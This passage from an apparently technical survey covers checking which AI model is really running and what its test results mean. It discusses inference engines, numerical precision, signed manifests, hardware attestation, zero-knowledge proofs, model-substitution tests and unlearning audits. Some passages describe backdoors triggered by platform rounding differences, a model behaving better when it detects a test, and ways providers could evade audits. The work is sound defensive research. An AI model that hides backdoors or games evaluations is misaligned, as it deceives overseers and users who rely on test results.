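The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text, can also have large effects. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five language models on six engines, keeping each model's weights, the prompts and the hardware the same. They processed one question at a time and always chose the most likely next token. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, which is popular for running models on personal computers.

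Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain much of that gap. It inserted an extra start-of-text token before each prompt and penalised tokens that had already appeared, which is unsuitable for calculations that have to reuse the same numbers. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and separately removing the penalty raised it by 11.7.

This was the most extreme case. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points. But Pape and colleagues found that some changes to an engine altered the answers to individual questions while leaving the overall score exactly the same.

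The success rate of attacks meant to make the DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests varied by 8.9 points between engines, while a Llama model resisted consistently. The benchmark has only 100 requests, so 8.9 points is about nine requests, and comparing the best and worst of six engines exaggerates the typical difference. The choice of engine could still change whether a model passes a safety test if the threshold lies between the highest and lowest rates.

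### Precision and batch size

Some differences remain even when two engines have the same settings. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a single engine and changed only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests the engine handles together). They tested 12 combinations, again always choosing the most likely next token.

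One reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. Each problem in the competition is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

As with the verifiers, the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding, so each setup gives the next token slightly different probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one setup gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model therefore produced a different word on each setup, and all the text after it could differ too. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write thousands of tokens before they answer.

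Users of a commercial service usually cannot control the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, notes that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results, so graphics processors are not inherently random. Outputs vary because the server's load changes from moment to moment, and the batch size changes with it (quoted in Willison 2025). According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, the laboratory ran one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

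Other remedies are partial. Yuan and colleagues store weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which removes most of the variation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to response times for small batches on one type of processor but does not guarantee identical outputs.

Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores, so rounding acts much like extra sampling error when a claim is about an average, such as the share of unsafe requests a model fulfils. A tester can repeat the test with several batch sizes and report a wider interval. But rounding can reverse the result when a claim is about the answer to one particular prompt.

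Rounding differences are a security risk if an attacker may have designed the weights. Pape and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that used numerical differences between platforms to activate backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test on the tester's hardware and misbehave on the user's, even though the weights have the same hash in both places.

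### What a claim has to name

A test result also depends on how the tester collects and scores the answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one model on GSM8K with different limits on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma then scored a single set of saved outputs with three programs for finding the final number in each answer, and the accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

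A claim about a model's behaviour should therefore identify much more than its weights:

| What to name | How to identify it | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Hashes in one manifest | An adapter that adds 1.2 to w breaks the toy network's specification |
| Configuration, tokenizer, prompt format and system prompt | Hashes in the same manifest | One extra token cost 7.4 points (Pape and colleagues) |
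| Inference engine | Version and full settings, including defaults | Up to 16.6 points between engines (Pape and colleagues) |
| Number format, hardware and batch size | Exact values, or the range that the test covered | Standard deviation of 9 points on 30 problems (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Sampling settings and output limit | Exact values | 0.08% or 93.18% (Verma) |
| Scoring method | Hash of the scoring program | 54.6% to 90.4% for the same text (Verma) |

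A proof needs less of this. For example, it needs no scoring program, but it does depend on the number format and order of operations, for the reasons Szász and colleagues gave.

Developers could write the system prompt and engine settings into a text file and put it in the folder before signing. The manifest would then cover that file, so nobody could change it later without detection. But a server could still ignore the file and use other settings.

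Researchers rarely report this much detail. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 major-conference papers whose authors ran language models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came with no code, only 36% named the inference engine. When a model is available only through a company's service, outsiders cannot see its files or many of its settings. For these models, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the date, the exact model name and any version fingerprint the service provides, and treating the result as one that may expire.

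### Signing a model's history

Several groups want to extend signatures from a model's finished files to the data and earlier models used to produce it. The OpenSSF format has space for records of these inputs, but support for them was still to come when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group best known for signed records of where images and videos come from, has adapted its format for AI models. In its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, each model has a signed record that lists its "ingredients", which are the base model and fine-tuning data for a fine-tuned model, or the previous checkpoint and training data for a checkpoint. If every developer followed this guidance, someone who found a flaw in one checkpoint could trace all the recorded models that descend from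 it.

Under the guidance, developers can record a model running with an adapter either as one fine-tuned model or as two models working together, so honest developers could describe the same system differently. One example also labels the hash of a weights file as SHA-1, an older function for which researchers published a collision in 2017.

Sharif's proposal is more ambitious. He posted it in March 2026 as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft is an individual submission, not an IETF standard, and that version expired on 2 October 2026. Its opening list of attacks gives several striking figures without references, so the list is poor evidence of how serious the threats are.

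The design is a chain of five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment and each output. Every record after the first contains a hash of the one before. For the training data, the developer hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, the developer could prove that a particular document was in the collection by revealing about 24 other hashes, without revealing any other documents.

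Much of the chain still relies on the signer's honesty. The example record for training data includes claims that all the data is licensed and that a search for malicious documents found none. A signature prevents anyone from altering these claims but doesn't show that they are true. Likewise, a signed record can name the data that supposedly produced a set of weights, but showing that the data produced those weights requires some form of proof of training.

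The quantization record lists how far rounding moved the weights in each layer, so that users can reject a model with unusually large errors. This check can miss an error that breaks the specification. Rounding w from 2.8 to 3 broke the toy network's specification, but the error was only 0.2, which is normal when rounding to whole numbers.

The last record attaches a signature and the hash of the weights to every output. This would protect users from anyone who altered an answer on its way to them, but not from a provider whose server ran a cheaper model and attached the expensive model's hash to its signed answers. Sharif's deployment record therefore includes a field for evidence from secure hardware about which weights the server loaded.

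## Attestation: tying a test result to the model that is running

Most people use large language models through a remote service that sends them text but not the weights, so they have no file to hash. They also can't rely on a hash that the provider attaches to its signed replies because, as Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next*, the signature comes from the party whose cheating users want to detect. Remote attestation instead relies on a report signed by a chip inside the provider's server.

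### From measured boot to a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read or alter while it runs. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host operating system never has. Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected single programs and had too little memory for large models. Newer ones, including AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect whole virtual machines.

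Isolation doesn't tell a user which program is inside the enclave, so the hardware also keeps a record, through a process called measured boot. The machine hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the result into a register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

Software can extend this register but cannot overwrite it. Changing any piece changes the final value, and nothing that runs later can undo the change.

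Remote attestation sends this record to an outside user. The chip puts the register's value in a report, adds any data that the enclave's program supplies, and signs the report with a key that software cannot extract. The user checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, then compares the register's value with the one published for a known program. If the user sends a random number for the report to include, nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

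The weights are usually too large to be part of the software the machine measures at startup. The enclave's program loads them afterwards, hashes them and adds the hash to the report. The hash is only as reliable as that program. The program could be written to report the same hash whatever it loaded, and the chip would still sign the report. To rely on the hash, users need the program's source code and a way to rebuild it and get the same measurement.

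A provider could also show users a genuine report from an enclave and then answer them from a different machine. To prevent this, the enclave generates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its report. Users encrypt their messages with that key, so only the enclave that produced the report can read them.

### How Attestable Audits works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to connect a safety test to later conversations with the tested model. They assume that the developer won't show anyone the weights, that the auditor won't show the developer the test questions, and that both are using somebody else's computers. Their system has three protocols, each of which runs in a fresh enclave:

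1. **Prepare.** This step is optional. The developer checks the enclave's report, encrypts the model M and uploads it. The enclave decrypts M, quantizes it to produce a smaller model M_q, hashes both and publishes a signed report with the two hashes. It then returns M_q to the developer in encrypted form.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads M_q and the auditor uploads the test program and its data, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test program or the model from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It publishes a single overall result, R, and a signed report.
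3. **Inference.** A new enclave downloads the earlier reports, loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match them. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives an encrypted reply with its own signed report.

| Protocol | What the chip signs, besides the software measurement | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hashes of M and M_q | The stated program computed M_q from M |
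| Audit | Hashes of M_q and of the test program and data | This test ran on M_q |
| Inference | Hash of the served model, the prompt, the reply and R | The reply came from these weights |

To check that a reply came from the audited model, a user verifies the chip maker's signature, confirms that the software measurement matches the published program, and looks up the model's hash in a public log of audit reports. If the served model is M_q, its hash appears in an audit report. If it is M, the user needs the prepare report to connect M to M_q.

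Schnabl and colleagues say that the audit report binds the hashes to the result, R, but their pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes R separately. Someone who intercepted R on its way to the log could change a failing score to a passing one without invalidating the signature. Adding R to the signed data would fix this.

The reports also don't show whether the test was good. The auditor and a regulator agree on its content beforehand, but the public sees only a hash of it. A model that detected the test and behaved better than usual during it would still receive a valid report.

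### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They quantized it to 4 bits to fit it in an Amazon Nitro enclave, which has no graphics processor (GPU). They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles), and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same quantized model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

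| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Running the quantized model in the enclave had no visible effect on its MMLU accuracy. Its score there lies between the two scores it got outside an enclave, which differ by 4 points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute that difference to random sampling of the answers.

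The 7.5-point gap between the enclave and the GPU is harder to interpret. The GPU version used 16-bit weights, but it also had a different context size (how much text the model can take in at once) and inference engine. Some of the gap may come from scoring, since the enclave's accuracy rises to 57.4% if unreadable answers are left out instead of counted as wrong. The paper also gives an unexplained figure of 54.6% for the 16-bit model. If that figure is its accuracy with unreadable answers counted as wrong, the gap with the same scoring is only 3.2 points, which could easily be chance with 500 questions.

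In the paper's summary, the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU. That figure matches the ordinary four-core machine, which costs $2.61 against the GPU's $0.12. The enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU. It runs at 1.84 tokens per second, so 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from the enclave's lack of a GPU. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary four-core machine, but it needed a server that cost twice as much to rent.

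### The audited weights and the served weights

The prepare protocol lets a developer test M_q but serve M. The signed report shows that a known program computed M_q from M, but it can't show whether the two models behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues say the protocol can convince others that the audit of M_q is "a valid approximation" for M, but the report doesn't support that conclusion.

The toy network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(w · x) shows what can go wrong. Suppose the developer serves w = 3.1 and the quantization program rounds w to the nearest multiple of 0.7, which is 2.8. The audited network, with w = 2.8, has a lowest output of 0.2, so it meets the specification that outputs stay above 0. The served network violates the specification by returning −0.1 at x = 1. Every hash is correct and every signature is valid, but even a mathematical proof about the audited network would not help the user.

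Evidence that a result carries over has to come from measuring both models. Schnabl and colleagues tested 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the Llama model outside the enclave and counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. The similar counts are mildly reassuring about ordinary quantization, but 12 out of 500 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%, so a fairly large change could have gone unnoticed. The tests also provide little evidence about weights that a dishonest developer has chosen so that rounding hides a fault, as in the toy example.

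Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the prepare step could also cover fine-tuning. The gap would probably matter more there, given how much ordinary fine-tuning weakened the models that Fraser and colleagues tested. An attested record of fine-tuning would identify a model's ancestor, but it would not show that the ancestor's test result holds for its descendants.

The simplest remedy is to audit the exact weights users will get. If the inference enclave accepts only M_q, the audit result applies directly to the served weights, and the safety claim no longer depends on the prepare report. The serving settings must still match the test settings. For the prototype's toxicity test, those included a short system prompt and a limit of 256 output tokens.

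### Whom the user has to trust

Attestation moves trust from the provider to the company that makes the secure hardware. Anyone who obtained that company's signing keys could forge reports, and a bug in its firmware could let an operator alter a running enclave. In the prototype, Amazon both supplies the secure hardware and runs the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that users can choose which report to believe. But each extra system receives a copy of the weights and the test questions, so breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

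Physical access is a particular worry when the provider owns the servers, because the provider is the party under suspicion and can open the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that enclaves are not designed to be secure against a physical attacker, so users have to judge the security of the surroundings separately. NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 GPU explicitly excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its protection, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 article from the technology consultancy noze. Physical attacks published in 2025 have undermined some of the hardware that produces attestations.

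Attestation itself offers a partial remedy for some software flaws. The attestation report identifies the firmware and software versions, so users can refuse any version with a known weakness. But they will still trust a flawed version until someone discovers and announces the weakness.

### Attested GPUs in 2025 and 2026

Most of the prototype's overhead disappears on GPUs that support enclaves. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 with and without this protection. The protection reduced tokens per second by 15.4% with one request at a time, but by only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service operates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-weight model and close to zero for a 70-billion-weight model. The overheads in both papers are far below the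 factor of 5 that Schnabl and colleagues expected from a production version of their system.

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues also reported that enclaves could not span several GPUs, so they expected that models too large for one GPU would still need the prepare step. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the link to the main processor. A user checks two reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's hardware about the GPUs. Such a system makes it more practical to audit a large model in the form in which a provider serves it.

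For ordinary GPUs, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes that the GPU do the heavy calculation and an enclave on the main processor check the results. To check whether Y = XW, the enclave can pick a random vector r and test whether Yr = X(Wr). For n × n matrices, this takes about n² steps, compared with about n³ to repeat the multiplication by the usual method, and a wrong Y is very unlikely to pass. An earlier system, Slalom, applied this check to the linear layers of a network, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

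Several companies now offer or use attested hardware, but what outsiders can verify varies a lot. Microsoft and Google sell it through their cloud services. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, combines attestation with published software images that outsiders can inspect. Google's Private AI Compute checks each server against "internal reference values", according to a November 2025 document that noze cites. Outsiders without those values cannot repeat the check. As *From Models to Services* points out, customers can switch on an enclave or verify its report only if the provider lets them.

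A service can also attest weights that differ from the ones people have in mind. Chutes, a hosting company, offers a "turbo" version of Google's Gemma 4 31B with "TEE" in its name. This version runs NVIDIA's 4-bit quantization, which is a different file from Google's original, although Chutes describes it as a serving configuration and not a different Google model. An accurate attestation would give the hash of NVIDIA's weights, so tests of Google's file would not automatically apply.

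### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the hidden data are the weights, and the statement is that they have a given hash and produce a given output from a given input.

To construct such a proof, the provider rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations between integers, then shows that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. Most of the equations describe matrix multiplications, in which each entry of the result is a sum of many products. A method called sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random questions, so checking a proof is fast even when constructing it is slow.

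*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test results. The provider runs the model on a benchmark and publishes the outputs, or only the score, with proofs that every output came from weights with the same hash. Later, a user can challenge the provider to prove that a particular reply came from weights with that hash. The provider can send replies immediately and construct the proofs afterwards, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

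Users need to challenge only a random sample of replies. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of replies, 44 random challenges have about a 99% chance of catching at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.01. This works only if the provider cannot tell in advance which replies users will challenge.

A proved score is still a test result. The proof rules out a fabricated score but does nothing about sampling error.

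South and colleagues worked with small models, the largest of them comparable to GPT-2. Costs have since fallen, but they remain high:

- zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight Llama model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). At that rate, 500 multiple-choice questions with one run each would take about 54 hours. Checking each proof took 2.4 seconds.
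- Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that zkLLM needs just under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-weight model to process 2,048 tokens.
- *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's per weight and token. Part of that comes from a faster GPU, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights.
- FlashProve, also from 2026 and not peer reviewed, does hide them. Song calls it the most efficient system he knows of and puts its proving time per GPU at about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to process the prompt.

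A start-up called Attestable claims a much higher speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement, so the claim deserves little confidence for now.

Most of these proofs have the same weakness as the prepare protocol. Song points out that they cover a version of the model rewritten in integers, whereas commercial services use floating-point numbers. The two versions can give different answers, especially in long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely, so a benchmark score proved for the integer version may not hold for the model that people use.

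Song's own design covers the floating-point model and allows for rounding errors, but it checks only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass every time. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that switches to a cheaper model for a whole reply. Lowering both limits to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. Even with the default settings, Song's prototype takes 450 seconds of GPU time to prove one reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

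### Testing a service from the outside

Without the provider's cooperation, users can only compare a service's behaviour with that of a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and found that most fail to detect when the provider has substituted a quantized version of the advertised model.

Researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the text of original models from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy ranged from about 49% to 52%, no better than guessing, although earlier research had reached about 98% with unrelated models. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable, because models rarely report their own size or precision correctly and a system prompt can instruct them to claim another identity. Benchmark scores were too close to help much either. One Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU in its original form and 77.8% in its 8-bit version.

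Model equality testing does better in some cases. The tester collects many short completions from the service and from the trusted copy, then checks whether the two sets differ more than they would if the texts were shuffled randomly between them. Cai and colleagues found that this test could detect some complete substitutions of large models. But when a provider used the substitute for only 20% of requests, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

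Log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, are much more revealing because they shift when the weights change even slightly. They also vary with hardware and software, so a tester has to allow for some difference. Access is a larger obstacle, because the tester needs a copy of the advertised model, which isn't available for proprietary models, and the provider has to share the scores. In March 2025, Amazon's Bedrock and Anthropic shared none, and OpenAI shared the top 20 for each token.

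A provider can defeat any of these tests by recognising likely test prompts and sending only those to the advertised model. Testers can make this harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

Newer research concentrates on relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a statistical fingerprint of each model from a reference service and compares it with the relay's output. The experiments cover 16 models from 10 families and include relays that mix genuine and substituted replies. This approach doesn't need the weights, so it can work for proprietary models. But a match shows only that the relay behaves like the reference service. If the developer had silently updated the model on that service, the relay could match it even though neither was running the evaluated weights.

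## Guarantees about a training procedure

Hashes and attestations can establish which weights are running, but they leave other questions open, such as whether training kept people's data private. The answer depends on what the training procedure would have produced from slightly different data, and the weights show only what it produced from the actual data.

A guarantee about a training procedure describes the distribution of weights it could produce, meaning which weights are possible and how likely each is. Some guarantees state that at least a given share of runs will meet a specification. Differential privacy instead compares the distributions produced by training on two similar datasets.

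### Differential privacy

A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Here δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit set by e^ε.

At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If an outcome has a 1% chance without Ann's record, it has at most a 7.4% chance with it, plus δ. If δ is 0, an attacker who starts out thinking Ann's record is equally likely to be in the data or not can end up at most 88% sure. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee on its own is very weak. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much any one record can change the weights at each step and adding random noise.

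The property can't belong to the weights, because procedures with different values of ε can produce the same weight. Suppose a procedure takes one person's answer to a yes-or-no question. It keeps the true answer with probability 88.1% and flips it otherwise, then sets w = 2.5 for yes and w = 2 for no. Since 88.1 / 11.9 is about 7.4, or e², this procedure has ε = 2 and δ = 0. A second procedure never flips the answer, so w = 2.5 is certain after a yes and impossible after a no, and no finite ε is possible with δ = 0. A third always sets w = 2.5, whatever the answer, which gives ε = 0.

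All three procedures can produce a file with w = 2.5, and the three files would have the same hash, even though one procedure is perfectly private and another provides no privacy.

Weights can still be evidence about the procedure. If a language model outputs a phone number that appeared only in Ann's record, it would almost certainly not have done so without that record, so the procedure very probably doesn't have a small ε. Failure to extract anything is much weaker evidence that ε is small, because the attacker may not have been good enough. A proof that the procedure has a small ε doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and it also covers anything later computed from the weights without using the training data again.

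### Why nobody can read unlearning off the weights

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model, usually because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. The safest method is to retrain from scratch without those records. That takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing weights instead.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that the usual standard for such adjustments makes no sense. Their argument has five steps:

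1. Under that standard, a model has forgotten a record if its weights match, or nearly match, weights that training without the record could have produced.
2. Each training step moves the weights by an average over a small batch of records, and different batches can have almost the same average.
3. A developer may therefore be able to replace every batch that contained the record with one that didn't, while every checkpoint stays where it was. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.
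4. The original weights then meet the standard in step 1, although nobody has changed them. The same weights have both learned from the record and forgotten it.
5. So unlearning can't be a property of the weights. It has to be defined by the algorithm that somebody ran.

As an example of forging, suppose a model has one weight, w, and each training step moves w halfway towards the average of its batch. Starting from w = 1, a batch containing 1 and 5 has an average of 3 and moves w to 2. A batch containing 2 and 4 has the same average, so it also moves w to 2. If the person who supplied the 5 asks for deletion, the developer can claim to have used the second batch and leave w unchanged.

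Only step 3 needs evidence for real networks. Large batches help the forger because their averages vary less. If the updates from individual records have total variance σ², the average over b records lies further than t from the overall mean with probability at most σ²/(bt²). With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, that limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. If the averages of two batches each lie within t of the mean, they are within 2t of each other, whoever's records the batches contain. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that the chance of successful forging approaches 1 as batches grow. However, the theorem's assumptions favor the forger, who may choose the batch size and draw unlimited fresh data.

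They also tried forging on LeNet5, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. To replace a step that had used a given record, they drew random batches from the data without that record and kept the batch whose update came closest to the real next checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 records, the distance between the forged and real weights was typically about 10⁻⁶. It was still below 10⁻⁴ when they drew the batches from only 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the data.

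The attack takes little compute. If a model was trained for 10 passes through the data, forging one record with 100 candidate batches for each step takes 1,000 training steps.

### How hard forging is

The forged steps were close to the real ones but not identical, and later researchers have disagreed about whether a close match should count as forgery. Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, think it should not. They devised a test for whether a training step is unforgeable, meaning that no other data would give the same update. Every checkpoint they sampled passed, including ones that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. The two results can both be right, because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step and Baluta and colleagues allow none. The difference matters in practice because small errors grew during training into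 clearly different final models.

A tolerance of zero is hard to enforce because a verifier who repeats a training step on a different graphics card will usually get weights slightly different from an honest developer's, due to the rounding described earlier. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors from repeating steps honestly on four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. The largest error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic on the original type of card. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times as large in BF16.

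Replacing one record in a batch of 100 was harder to catch, and in BF16 the forger's error was sometimes as small as an honest one. But the same record comes up once in every pass through the data, so the forger has to succeed each time. In the more precise formats, the error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest level during training. It was largest when the model was still getting the record badly wrong, as often happens early in training, because such a record changes the weights a lot and few other records change them in the same direction.

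The tolerance is hard to choose. For LeNet on MNIST, Suliman and colleagues found honest errors of about 10⁻⁸ when they repeated the calculation on the same type of card, but up to 10⁻⁶ between two types. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ could therefore reject an honest developer, while one who set it at 10⁻⁶ might accept forgeries as good as the best that Thudi and colleagues reported.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable replacement records are. For records of d numbers and a forged update that must match the real one to within t, they prove under mild assumptions that the volume of records that work is at most on the order of t^((d−r)/2), where r is smaller than d and depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter shrinks this limit by a factor of 10 billion. A forger searching at random would almost never find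 a close enough match, and Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger who built one deliberately would need odd-looking data that an auditor could spot.

These replies weaken the forging attack more than the conclusion Thudi and colleagues drew from it. Each check needs a log of the training run, with its checkpoints and batches, so nobody can carry it out with the final weights alone. Duplicate records are a problem even with a log. If two customers supplied identical records and one asks for deletion, the developer can substitute the other customer's record and reproduce every training step exactly.

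### Changing what "forgotten" means

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) proposes a definition of forgetting that is also checked on the model but does not compare it with a retrained one. A model has forgotten some records if an observer can learn almost nothing from its behaviour about whether data came from the retained set alone or from a mixture that also includes the deleted records. Anyone with the released model and the original dataset can check this, so it is a claim about one set of weights.

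The promise is also different, because a model that learned from Ann's record could meet this standard unchanged if the record left no distinctive trace. Ann may care only about such a trace, but the model would still violate a rule that forbids the use of her data.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends statistical guarantees about a deployed model's outputs, together with protection against reconstructing training data from the weights. Its best example is an image model that generated pictures of SpongeBob, a copyrighted cartoon character, even though its carefully licensed training data contained none. Removing records and retraining can't solve that problem, because the data has no pictures of SpongeBob to remove.

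Tests of outputs are easier to cheat, however. The method in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) changes a model's responses without updating its internal representations, and verifiers that looked only at outputs accepted the result as real unlearning. The change in responses might be good enough for a copyright holder worried about pictures, but it would not be for someone worried that a thief will extract personal data from the weights.

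### Auditing an unlearning algorithm

If unlearning is a property of the algorithm, a regulator has to test the algorithm. Certified unlearning defines this property formally, using an inequality from differential privacy. For any set of deleted records, the distribution of models after unlearning must be within (ε, δ) of the distribution that some reference procedure would produce from the retained data alone.

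Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, devised a test of such claims that repeats three steps many times:

1. Split some of the data into batches and pick half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retained data plus the chosen half, then run the unlearning algorithm to remove that half.
3. Give the auditor only the resulting model and ask which batches it had once seen.

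If the unlearning is perfect, the guesses are right half the time. A higher success rate implies a minimum value for ε. The table shows these minimums, at 95% confidence, for an image task (CIFAR-100, with the deleted images chosen at random) and for a model trained on Shakespeare's plays.

| Unlearning method | Proof | Minimum ε, images | Minimum ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping: limit the size of the weights and add noise | Yes | about 0 | not tested |
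| Hessian-based: estimate the effect of the records and subtract it | Only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Train further on the retained data | None | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Train to do worse on the deleted data, then train on the rest | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |

An ε of 142.5 allows some outcomes to be nearly 10⁶² times as likely under one distribution as under the other. The proof for the Hessian-based method is correct, but it assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. A developer who quoted the theorem for a neural network without checking that assumption would be making a false claim about privacy.

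The zero in the first row is weak evidence of privacy. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also got zero for versions of model clipping whose certified ε was as high as 100,000, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The audit gives only a lower limit on ε, so the true value could be anywhere between zero and the certified value. The gap between the audited and certified values was much smaller in their tests on simple convex problems, where stronger attacks were available.

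The method in the last row had a minimum ε of 0.17 on Shakespeare and 79.5 on the other dataset, so someone who audited it only on Shakespeare would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Audits also take a lot of computation. Each test of an unproven method took 60 cycles of training and unlearning, 50 to calibrate the auditor's guesses and 10 to score them. For model clipping, the auditor had to learn to distinguish 20 possible choices of batches, which at 50 runs each means 1,000 cycles before scoring. That much computation is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

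### Where the procedure begins and ends

A guarantee about a training procedure can fail because it leaves out part of the procedure. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) proved in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* that the approximate unlearning methods available at the time fail when developers choose a model's settings with common techniques such as cross-validation.

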